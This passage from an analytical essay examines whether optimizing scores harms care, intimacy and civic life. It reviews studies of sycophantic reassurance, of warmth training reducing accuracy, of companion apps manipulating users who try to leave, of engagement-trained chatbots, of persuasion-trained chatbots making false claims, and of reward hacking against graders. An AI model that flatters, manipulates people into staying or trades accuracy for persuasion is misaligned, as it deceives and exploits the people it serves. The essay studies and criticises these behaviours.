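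Before training, the model gave this reassurance to 34 percent of the posters who were at fault. After training with no validation-seeking characters, the figure was still 34 to 36 percent, but it rose by three or four percentage points for every ten points added to those characters' share. The model had become readier to reassure everybody, including the people who were right, though it was no worse at telling the two groups of posters apart.

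Asking for honesty gave little protection. When posters who were at fault asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, unjustified reassurance still rose by 11 points, compared with 13 points when they didn't ask. If Edith's companion learned from users like these, it might reassure her after a quarrel with her daughter even if she asked for its frank opinion.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a different reward, a rating of the whole conversation by a model that didn't know the character's hidden wish. This reduced the effect only somewhat, probably because the rating still reflected how the characters reacted. Changing how the score was calculated helped less than changing whose reactions it measured.

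In another version, the model could see each character's wish during training. When characters asked for validation, it learned to reassure them at least 96 percent of the time, whether or not they were at fault. In one sense the model was attending to a particular person, but it responded to what they wanted to hear rather than what they needed, and Tronto's four phases begin with need.

### Does warmth make models less accurate?

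A model could also become less reliable because warmth itself conflicts with accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested five models of different sizes. They had the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content, and trained the models to imitate the new versions. They then asked the models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

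The warm models made more mistakes than the original models. The increase was 10 to 30 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, but it averaged 7.4 points in the main analysis. The difference grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness. Warm models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, and they did worst when users expressed both a false belief and an emotion.

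To check whether retraining in any style would have done this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so warmth seemed to be responsible.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that the training conversations were too unlike the test questions, and that training on unsuitable material in any tone makes models lose some of their abilities. They assembled 15,870 conversations of the same kind and trained three small models on either the original replies or warm versions. They also built a set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, for which they compared warm replies with replies whose tone suited the task, such as direct for maths, firm for correcting users and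 warm for emotional support.

The table shows changes in percentage points for the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, in that order. The honesty test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs.

| Training material | Maths | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| General conversations, original tone | −14, +1, −27 | −16, +32, −26 |
| General conversations, warm tone | +2, −3, −23 | −8, +34, −11 |
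| Examples like the test, warm tone | −1, −4, 0 | −23, −9, −13 |
| Examples like the test, tone suited to task | +2, −3, 0 | −8, +20, −6 |

The first two rows support Shi and colleagues. Training on general conversations often did at least as much damage in the original tone as in the warm one. Better-matched examples also prevented most of the losses in maths.

The honesty results are less favourable to them. With the better-matched examples, uniform warmth reduced honesty in all three models, and a tone suited to the task scored better in each. The test has only 125 questions and its results vary widely, so the exact numbers aren't very informative. But the results fit the idea that a model can be warm safely if it learns when to be warm, and that warmth in every reply has drawbacks.

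Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold-style test on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while Shi and colleagues' models had about 8 billion. Smaller models may lose more of their abilities in any retraining. Repeating Shi and colleagues' experiment with larger models would help settle this.

These experiments trained models to imitate examples, without using an empathy score as a reward. Shi and colleagues ran one smaller experiment that used such a reward. A judge model scored replies for how well they understood the user, how warmly they expressed that understanding and whether they met an unspoken need. The reward also included a rating of general quality and penalties for long replies. After training, the model's counselling score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its scores for factual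 recall and honesty each fell by about 6 points. The experiment was a single run on one model, with no comparison model trained on the same material for a different reward, so it can't show that the empathy score caused the losses.

### Scores in human care

Human carers have worked under scores for much longer. In 2002, the United States government began publishing quality measures for nursing homes nationwide, such as how many residents had pressure sores. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (2012), Susan Feng Lu found that after publication began, homes improved on the published measures but got worse on others that the public couldn't see. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this result when staff have limited time and managers reward only some of their work.

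Rachel Werner, Tamara Konetzka and Gregory Kruse (2009) found a different pattern when they studied the policy's effect on unpublished aspects of care for people recovering after a hospital stay. These improved most in homes that scored well, or improved a lot, on the published measures. In low-scoring homes they stayed the same or got worse. Good managers may have used the measures to improve care generally, while struggling ones may have moved staff to the aspects of care that were published.

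In one trial, scoring suffering helped cancer patients without anyone trying to optimize the score. Ethan Basch and colleagues (2017) studied 766 people having chemotherapy for advanced cancer at a New York hospital. Some patients, chosen at random, regularly graded symptoms such as pain and nausea on a computer, and nurses received an alert when a symptom was severe or getting worse. After six months, quality of life had improved for 34 percent of these patients, compared with 18 percent of those who had the usual care. Their median survival was also longer, at 31.2 months compared with 26.0. A later trial at 52 American cancer practices again found better quality of life, but no clear difference in survival.

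In Tronto's terms, the scores helped nurses notice a need, and the nurses then decided how to respond. No nurse earned a bonus for lower pain scores, so nobody had a reason to discourage patients from reporting pain.

Targets can help too. English hospitals were once under strong pressure to deal with emergency patients within four hours. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimate that the target shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their deaths by about 14 percent. It also led doctors to admit more patients to hospital than they otherwise would have. The benefit outweighed this distortion, probably because waiting is dangerous for some emergency patients. Waiting time is therefore much closer to what matters than a tapped face is.

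Numbers contributed to neglect at Stafford Hospital, but they also helped expose it. Patients lay in soiled sheets or couldn't reach their water. Robert Francis's public inquiry (2013) partly blamed managers' concentration on waiting-time targets and the hospital's finances. But unusually high death rates in national statistics, along with complaints from patients' relatives, helped prompt the regulator's investigation.

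### A bad proxy or a bad idea

Most of these failures seem to result from bad proxies. Each score omitted something people can name, such as honesty or the unpublished parts of nursing care, and sometimes changing the score or the training changed the result. The best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that unjustified reassurance didn't increase when the training included no validation-seeking characters. If rewarding good feelings always led to flattery, unjustified reassurance should have increased there too. But they measured only one kind of failure, so their result doesn't show that the model became good at care.

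Improving a score takes more than making it more accurate. Some people want reassurance, and developers who remove them from the training have decided that some good feelings shouldn't count. They may well be right, but their decision depends on a view about when reassurance is good for someone. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), which tests language models in simulated emergency care, describes a similar conflict, in which training a model to satisfy patients may teach it to break medical guidelines when patients want something that the evidence doesn't support.

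Some proposed improvements also don't address the problem. *Echo-N1* (2025) adds a reward for sounding human to a reward for empathy, which doesn't directly protect honesty. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a penalty when the emotion in a reply is too similar to the emotion in the user's message. This might stop a companion from making an angry person angrier. But it wouldn't penalize a cheerful lie, and it could penalize a companion for answering Edith's grief with sadness.

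Better graders help, but they may not be enough. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with a weak and a strong grader on medical and scientific questions. The weak grader agreed with a panel of other graders 76 to 82 percent of the time, and the strong one 92 percent. With the weak grader, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. The strong grader reduced this gap but still gave credit for some things the panel rejected. Comfort is probably harder to grade than a medical answer, because people agree less about what a good reply would be.

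A better proxy still wouldn't satisfy Noddings's first condition, that the carer acts for the other person's sake. Someone who accepts that condition has a reason to deny that the companion's comfort is care, and to object if the agency uses the companion to replace Edith's carer. But the condition gives little reason to forbid the score, since a hot-water bottle doesn't care about Edith either and nobody thinks it wrong to measure how warm it keeps her.

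A variant of the six-month trial of voice companions could test whether better proxies would be enough. Researchers could train one companion on users' mood at the end of each conversation, a second on mood with a minimum standard of honesty, and a third on the same measures as the second plus users' own opinion a month later and a nurse's judgement of whether the companion had met their needs. A fourth would have no reward for comfort. Assessors who didn't know which companion each user had would then judge how the users were doing.

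If the harm shrank with each better reward and the third companion did at least as well as the fourth, the problem would be the proxy. If every improved reward led to a new kind of harm and the fourth companion kept doing better than the third, the case for banning the optimization of comfort would be strong.

Neither result would show that scoring care is harmful when nobody uses the score as a reward. To test that, a care agency could tell a randomly chosen half of its carers that clients will rate their visits, but that no manager will see the ratings and nothing will depend on them. If those carers still became less willing to leave a bed unmade to sit with someone who was crying, the scoring itself would be causing the harm, and there would be a case for banning measurement.

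## Intimacy: AI companions, dating apps and relationship tracking

People want friends and lovers to act out of affection for them, so motive is a larger part of the good in these relationships than it is in nursing. A carer who thinks only about a bonus can still wash Edith properly and give her the right pills. But if Joan rang every Sunday only to keep up a score, Edith would be getting much less than she thought, however pleasant the calls were.

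This makes intimacy the strongest case for the corruption argument. Affection responds to a particular person, and someone who shows it only to raise a number is responding to the number. But numbers can also help people show affection. A forgetful husband who sets a daily reminder to ask about his wife's work may do so because he loves her. We would doubt his motive if the questions began to annoy her and he kept asking because they earned him points.

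An AI companion may have no affection to offer. If so, training it to keep customers can't corrupt its affection, though it may make the imitation more convincing. But Edith's fondness for the companion would be real. If the supplier trained the companion to deepen that fondness because fond customers keep subscribing, it would be using her affection as a source of income. If a man made a widow fall in love with him for her pension, people would object mainly to what he did to her, whatever he felt himself. The argument can therefore apply to the human side of the relationship even if the machine feels nothing.

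### Couples who keep score

In *The Quantified Relationship*, Danaher, Nyholm and Earp (2018) discuss couples who use technology to track their relationship, turn it into a game or watch each other. One app, Kouply, gave partners points for romantic gestures and let them compete with other couples on a leaderboard. Other apps counted sexual encounters or showed a partner's location. The three authors consider eight objections and answer all but the last.

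| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Couples will lose interest and return to old habits | They can experiment, and an app that fails does little harm |
| Apps reward the wrong things, or put quantity before quality | Designers can find better measures, and some couples value what the apps count |
| Keeping score turns love into a trade | Some couples do well with formal exchange, and informal give and take can hide unfairness |
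| Surveillance replaces trust | Many couples already lack trust, and surveillance they both agree to might help |
| Apps treat love as a means to other things, such as fitness | People can value love for itself and for its benefits |
| Apps reinforce gender stereotypes and expose women to monitoring | This is a serious risk, but tracking can also reveal unequal housework |
| Apps make couples responsible for problems that society should solve | Shared data could draw attention to those problems |
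| Companies and partners collect intimate information | The paper sets this aside because other writers have discussed it widely |

Danaher and colleagues start from the view that there are many kinds of good relationship, that partners must consent, and that relationships without apps are often unfair or unhappy. They conclude that couples should approach tracking with "cautious openness".

Their best example is Bethany Soule and Daniel Reeves, a couple who bid against each other for chores. Whoever asks for the least money does the job and gets paid. Both think the system is fair, and they leave parts of their life together unpriced. But Soule and Reeves created Beeminder, an app for tracking personal goals, so they probably like numbers more than most couples do. Their case refutes the claim that keeping score always spoils a relationship, but it is weak evidence of what usually happens.

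The reply about keeping score also draws on Brennan and Jaworski's point that people can change what money means. This answers the worry that a points system expresses coldness, but not the worry that partners who count favours will start to resent each other, which is a prediction about behaviour. Danaher and colleagues doubt that many people would come to care more about winning a relationship game than about the relationship, but Nguyen's story of friends who cancelled dinners to make up their step counts is a reason to be less confident of that.

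Surveillance between partners is harder to defend. *The Quantified Relationship* would ban covert spying apps if possible, but suggests exploring apps that partners agree to use for a fixed period and can't easily switch off. A frightened partner might agree to this and then be unable to withdraw, so making the apps hard to switch off would do the most harm to people whose consent was weakest.

Measuring alone causes few of these problems. A couple who learn that one does 20 hours of housework a week and the other 6 can argue more productively about it. Some sex therapists ask people to record what they enjoy, which can help those who find it hard to say. The corruption argument applies once partners act to earn points in an app, and even then they can delete it.

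### What dating apps rank

Dating apps have about 350 million users a year. They choose which profiles, mostly of strangers, each user sees and in what order. According to the sociologist Apryl Williams, a user's place in that order depends largely on how attractive the algorithm rates their looks and how often other highly rated users have responded to them. If many users reject people with a certain feature, the software may therefore learn to show similar profiles less often, even to users who don't share the prejudice.

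The platform can then charge users to bypass its ranking. Tinder's paid "Boost" moves a profile to the top of other people's recommendations for half an hour. In 2022 a Swedish consumer organization, Sveriges Konsumenter, reported that Tinder charged some customers up to 12 times as much as others for the same service, without explaining why. Tinder has since promised the European Commission that it won't personalize prices without clearly telling users. A dating company also has mixed incentives to help people find lasting love, because happy couples are good publicity but it may lose two subscribers each time a couple forms.

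Political philosophers have recently judged dating apps by three claims that people have on one another: freedom from interference such as harassment, equal standing, and help improving their choices when the burden on others is reasonable. People have no right to a date, but they do have an interest in living where others don't treat people of their race or disability as generally unfit for love.

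Dating apps help with all three claims, though unevenly. Some reduce unwanted contact by letting people exchange messages only after both have shown interest. They also let people search without their neighbours finding out, which matters most to sexual minorities. The Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 24 percent of partnered lesbian, gay and bisexual Americans had met their partner through online dating, compared with 9 percent of straight Americans. But racial filters encourage users to exclude whole groups, and a wrongly banned user may have no real chance to appeal.

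These are mostly complaints about power, which Satz could accept without deciding what love is for. Ranking strangers also isn't the comparison that Raz thinks friends must refuse to make, because there is no friendship yet to trade. Two people introduced by an algorithm can love each other as much as two who met by chance.

A ban on scoring would remove much of what makes dating apps useful, especially to a gay man in a small town who has few people to meet. It would also make discrimination harder to detect, because that requires counting how often the app shows each group's profiles. An app has to show profiles in some order, and even listing people by the date they joined favours some of them. It is therefore better to ask what the ranking should aim for. An app could optimize for renewed subscriptions, or for whether people say six months later that they are glad they met, though the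 second aim would require more measurement.

### Training a companion to keep people talking

A dating app drops out of a relationship once two people have met, whereas the supplier of an AI companion controls one side of the conversation for as long as it lasts. Some suppliers have used that control to increase how much people talk. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, described an early method at Chai Research, whose app offers artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters:

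1. Collect conversations and label each of the chatbot's replies by whether the user continued talking afterwards.
2. Train a reward model to predict that label for new replies.
3. Have the chatbot draft several replies, four in one set of experiments, and send the one with the highest predicted score.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating, which made conversation length a convenient proxy for enjoyment. The best version of their chatbot increased average conversation length by up to 70 percent and the number of returning users by more than 30 percent.

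The simplest version of the labels counts the last reply in every conversation as a failure. Suppose Edith says she is going to bed. If the companion replies "Sleep well" and she leaves, the reply scores 0. If it asks whether she is angry with it and she answers, the reply scores 1.

Large companies have since used more elaborate methods. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the social chatbots that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward in training came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Other models predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and Meta used these predictions to choose training examples. Meta tested eight versions on the public, comparing each with the old one for seven days. Seven of the eight increased use, by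 up to 8.8 percent on a measure of how widely people used the chatbots and 19.4 percent on a measure of how deeply.

A rule against training on session length would not cover most of this, because the main reward was people's judgement of what is engaging. Nie and colleagues also tracked safety and how well the chatbots followed instructions, so use wasn't their only concern. But a week may be too short to show whether the extra conversation benefits people.

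### Replies to a goodbye

If AI companions learn to avoid endings, this should show when users try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty.

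Researchers found manipulation in 59 percent of PolyBuzz's answers, 57 percent of Talkie's, 31 percent of Replika's, 26.5 percent of Character.AI's and 13.5 percent of Chai's. They found none in the answers of Flourish, an app designed to support wellbeing, so a companion app can operate without manipulation.

De Freitas and colleagues note that suppliers have a motive for this behaviour, because continued use brings in money and many companion apps lose a lot of their customers over time. They leave open whether the behaviour came from training, developers' instructions or some other source. Chai's low figure is a reason not to assume that training for longer conversations explains the behaviour, though Chai may have changed its methods since 2023. The researchers also picked popular characters at random on three of the apps, and some of those characters may have been written to be possessive.

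To see whether the tactics worked, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied to the goodbye in one of six ways, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Companion's answer | Average extra seconds | Average extra messages | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
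|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

People stayed because the hint made them curious or because several of the other answers made them angry enough to reply, not because they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative answer, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 percent were polite. One told the pleading companion, "You have been more than enough."

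These results undermine Chai's assumption that longer conversations are more enjoyable. In a further experiment, the hint greatly lengthened conversations while enjoyment stayed about the same. The table also suggests that competition won't solve the problem, because the tactic that kept people longest did not make them more eager to quit. But the participants were paid strangers who said goodbye when told to. The experiments show that a sentence can delay someone by a minute or so, but not how hearing such sentences every night affects people.

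### A month or a year with a companion

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer test in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI system for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model associated with relationship-seeking, such as expressing emotion and showing interest in a bond with the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they made five versions of the system, from cold and formal to very warm, like the different doses in a drug trial, and randomly assigned participants to them.

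They distinguished liking (how engaging and likeable people found the system) from wanting (how much people wished to continue). In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher for engagement than the cold ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. But over the month, people who used the relationship-seeking versions were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened slightly from week to week. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future.

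Sadness at parting is normal between friends, so it isn't a sign of harm by itself. Kirk and colleagues note that people's excitement fades in healthy relationships too, while their attachment grows. In their trial, though, people felt less understood over the weeks, and the relationship-seeking versions of the AI had no detectable effect on loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing.

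About 23 percent of participants came to want the system more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. The estimate rises to one extra person for every 11 among those who also discussed emotional topics instead of politics. These estimates come from trends in ratings over one month, and they don't mean that one user in 11 becomes addicted.

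Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the warmest version put some people off. A company that maximized attachment might therefore end up with a companion that seemed fairly restrained. The results also suggest that a company training on first impressions, or comparing versions for only a week, would overestimate how much people would keep enjoying a relationship-seeking companion.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. Every group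 used a chatbot, so the season or another outside influence could explain both changes.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month might both talk more and feel lonelier. The type of chatbot was randomly assigned, and at the same amount of use, people assigned the expressive voice were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned text. They also used it for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and comparing people at equal use leaves out any harm from the extra time. Still, Fang and colleagues' findings are a reason not to assume that people always become more dependent on a chatbot when it is more humanlike.

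The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 people who already used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At follow-up, those who used companions more intensively spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. Both links were weak. One standard deviation more use went with 0.17 standard deviations less contact, and one standard deviation less contact went with about 0.14 standard deviations lower wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link between use and wellbeing of about 0.02, which is very small. Use, contact and wellbeing were also all measured in the same follow-up survey, so losing touch with friends may have led people to their companions.

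AI companions may not be unusually habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

### Measuring attachment without maximizing it

These studies are good evidence that design affects attachment, and weaker evidence that companions usually harm people. None of them shows that measuring intimacy is harmful. Kirk's participants all answered the same questions about loneliness and sadness, so the questions can't explain the differences between versions.

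The studies also show why someone should measure these things. A supplier that recorded only minutes of use would know that Edith talked to her companion every evening, but not whether she enjoyed it or had stopped seeing Joan. Kirk and colleagues could distinguish liking from wanting only because they asked about both, repeatedly. Measurement can reveal benefits too. De Freitas and other colleagues had earlier found that companions can reduce loneliness, and it would be wrong to dismiss that finding because the apps also respond badly when people leave.

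Intimate measurements need protection. People in Kirk's trial felt fairly comfortable telling even the coldest version of the AI personal things, and a company can lose or sell what they say. That is a reason to limit who may keep the records and for how long, but it doesn't justify forbidding companies to ask their users whether they are lonely.

The case against maximizing attachment for profit is stronger, though part of it is inference. Chai and Meta report that their methods increased use, whereas Kirk and colleagues measured wellbeing but varied a model's warmth directly instead of training it to keep customers. To show that training for retention leaves people worse off, a trial would have to train a model that way and measure its users' wellbeing.

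People may stay with an AI companion because they are reluctant to hurt someone, as their polite replies to its pleas show. Defenders could point out that novelists and makers of word games also try to keep people's attention, and habit alone would not justify a special rule for companions. But a supplier that trains a companion to exploit this reluctance profits from people's kindness towards something that may not be able to receive it. Relationship-seeking versions also made Kirk's participants somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, which could make leaving even harder.

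This supports a ban on rewarding companions for users' attachment, or for keeping users in conversations they are trying to leave. Suppliers could still make companions pleasant, or train them on what users think of the experience months later. The ban would be hard to enforce, since rewarding a companion for being "engaging" can produce much the same behaviour as rewarding it for minutes of use.

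Penalizing a high dependence score in the reward would also be risky. The companion might learn to discourage Edith from admitting that she misses it, which would lower the score and leave her just as attached. It would be safer for an independent body to ask a sample of users every few months how often they see their friends and whether they still enjoy the companion. The supplier could redesign or withdraw the companion in response to the answers, but couldn't use them for training.

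## Civic life: ranking, persuasion and deliberation

Citizens make decisions that all of them have to live with, so they can fairly expect reasons from one another, even if they mostly don't want the affection that Edith and Joan want from each other. Suppose Edith's council proposes to close the day centre for older people and spend the money on buses. Residents who favour the buses should be able to tell Edith why, and she should have a chance to answer.

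The civic version of the corruption argument starts from the premise that voting, debating and serving on a jury have value partly because citizens do them for reasons they could give one another. If so, a system may raise a civic measure without promoting that value. A voice companion could increase turnout by warning Edith that her neighbours would find out if she stayed at home. A chatbot could increase agreement by wearing down everyone who objected. Software that predicted each resident's opinion would let the council skip the debate in which some of them might have changed their minds.

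People also vote out of habit or spite, and those votes count, so the argument can't require every citizen to vote for good reasons. It is more plausible if it requires only that citizens have the opportunity to do so. In the Swiss survey, an offer of money halved support for a nuclear waste site. That result fits the idea that people treat some public questions as matters of duty, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

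The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) raises a different concern, about power, in *Governing the Algorithmic City*. Social networks, search engines and online shops now shape how people reach one another, and he thinks their owners govern those relationships. He accepts this power only if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures, and belongs to someone with the authority to use it.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar tests the last condition by imagining an AI system that runs all public communication. It protects people's rights, serves their interests and shares the benefits fairly. People could still ask what gives it the right to rule them. A more accurate reward wouldn't answer that question, which is about who chose the reward.

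### Every feed has an order

A social media platform has far more posts than anyone can read, so it has to put some of them first. Lazar concludes that platforms can't avoid intervening in public communication and can only choose how they do it.

Showing the newest posts first comes closest to neutrality. Lazar grants that this treats users more equally in one respect, because the platform doesn't judge whose posts are worth reading. But it leaves users to filter posts themselves, and makes it harder to direct many people's attention to the same abuse of power. If the council announces the closure at nine in the morning, sixty sofa advertisements may be above the announcement by the time Edith's daughter gets home from work.

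Lawmakers therefore can't ban ordering. A ban on all optimization would in effect require newest-first or some other fixed order, which would also favor some people over others. Newest-first, for example, favors those who post most often.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared showing the newest posts first with ranking by engagement, which favours posts users are likely to reply to, share or linger over. The researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets, shown in random order.

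Readers judged that the engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. They also felt somewhat worse about that side after reading them. Overall, people liked the engagement-ranked tweets very slightly more than the newest ones, but they liked the political tweets among them less. Twitter had found in its own tests that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for political posts, time spent was a poor guide to what people wanted to see.

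Feelings about a tweet may fade quickly. When researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed during the 2020 American election, they found no effect on polarization. A more targeted change did affect polarization in an experiment by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) and published in *Science* in 2025. Their browser extension, which didn't need the platform's cooperation, reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those that expressed at least four.

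The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down for some people and added more for others, while comparison groups kept their usual feeds. People who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler. Sessions, shares and likes showed no clear change, so a platform might be able to reduce hostility without losing much business.

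The effect is small, and its plausible range for the warmer group runs from almost nothing to about four degrees. Piccardi and colleagues measured it the day after the experiment ended, so they can't say how long it lasted. But researchers who tested alternative ranking algorithms on three platforms for six months during the same election also narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by 1.5 degrees.

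Somebody still has to decide which attitudes count as a threat to democracy. One of the eight is opposition to cooperation between the parties, which can be a reasonable response to a party that is defending an injustice. Requiring four attitudes makes the system less likely to demote an honest refusal to compromise, but doesn't rule it out. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that possible concerns about censorship led the team not to remove any posts from people's feeds. Keeping the posts partly addresses those concerns, but few people will see a post that a platform ranks five-hundredth.

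### Three targets for a feed

A platform could rank posts by what users say they want, or by how much people who usually disagree with each other all approve of them, rather than by engagement.

| Target | What the platform measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Replies, shares and time spent | Whether people are glad they saw the post, and whether it is true |
| Stated preference | Answers to questions such as "Do you want to see more like this?" | Things people need to hear but would rather not |
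| Agreement across divides | Approval from people who usually disagree | Truth, and complaints that only one side recognizes |

Milli and colleagues tried the second target by picking the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had rated. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked ones, mainly because this method dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both lists. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this one-sidedness. With only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, they couldn't test whether people would welcome polite posts from their opponents.

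Another of Lazar's objections to relying on what users want is that platforms help form those wants. Someone who has spent years reading angry posts may have come to prefer them.

Ranking by agreement across divides is often called bridging. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) explains how it works on Pol.is, a website for public consultations, and in Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X. People rate each other's statements, software uses the ratings to work out who tends to agree with whom, and the system selects statements that appeal to people who otherwise rarely agree.

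In a simplified example, half the residents of Edith's town are over 50. "Keep the day centre open" gets 95 percent approval from the older half and 55 percent from the younger half, or 75 percent overall. "The council should explain its budget clearly" gets 70 percent from both. A system that scores each statement by its approval in the less enthusiastic group will rank the budget statement first, by 70 to 55, even though it has less support overall. Scoring this way makes sense for finding common ground, but it is a poor guide to what the dispute is about. Early campaigns against an injustice would usually score badly, because the people who benefit from the injustice tend not to approve of them.

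Lazar's own proposal would require more measurement. Platforms would define measurable versions of the interests that public communication serves, such as knowledge, recognition and working together, and then check whether their designs help. One of those interests is what Lazar calls civic robustness, the capacity of people subject to power to form a public that can hold it to account. Nobody has a good measure of civic robustness, and a platform that maximized a bad one might only produce more petitions. A more cautious platform could rank posts by one of the three targets and use the other two to check what it was losing.

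### Training chatbots to persuade

A ranking system chooses among things people have already written, while a chatbot can write a new argument for each reader and adjust it after every reply.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how far chatbots can shift political views, using 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to move them towards a particular view, and rated it again. After conversations averaging nine minutes, participants had moved about 9 points further towards that view than people who had no such conversation. In one follow-up, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

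To make the chatbots more persuasive, the researchers then used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot used these predictions to choose among at least 12 drafts of each reply, as Chai's did to prolong conversations. This made the openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. A model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

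Other ways of making chatbots more persuasive often reduced accuracy more. The most persuasive instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. When a later version of GPT-4o followed it, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features they tested would move people by 15.9 points, but almost 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent in their experiments.

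The false claims may not have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims best predicted persuasion, and a chatbot that produces many claims quickly may get more of them wrong. If so, engineers might be able to penalize inaccuracy without losing much persuasive power, though they have no reason to if they are training only for persuasion.

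These results make the civic argument harder to apply, because the chatbots mostly offered people reasons. Tailoring appeals to the individual added less than a point, and some well-known psychological techniques did worse than telling the model to be persuasive. Like a barrister, the chatbots would have argued just as fluently for the opposite view, but a barrister faces an opponent and has a duty not to mislead the court. If a bus company paid for a chatbot to discuss the day centre with Edith, the chatbot could make 22 factual claims in a few minutes, and nobody would be there to challenge the six or seven false ones.

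The participants were paid and the models were from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for today's models or for people who can leave the conversation when they like. Even so, there is a reasonable case for restricting training that rewards changes in political opinion without checking accuracy. Enforcing this would require measurement. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model to check more than 466,000 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

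### Machines that look for agreement

Engineers can also train a system to find a position that a divided group will accept. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works as follows:

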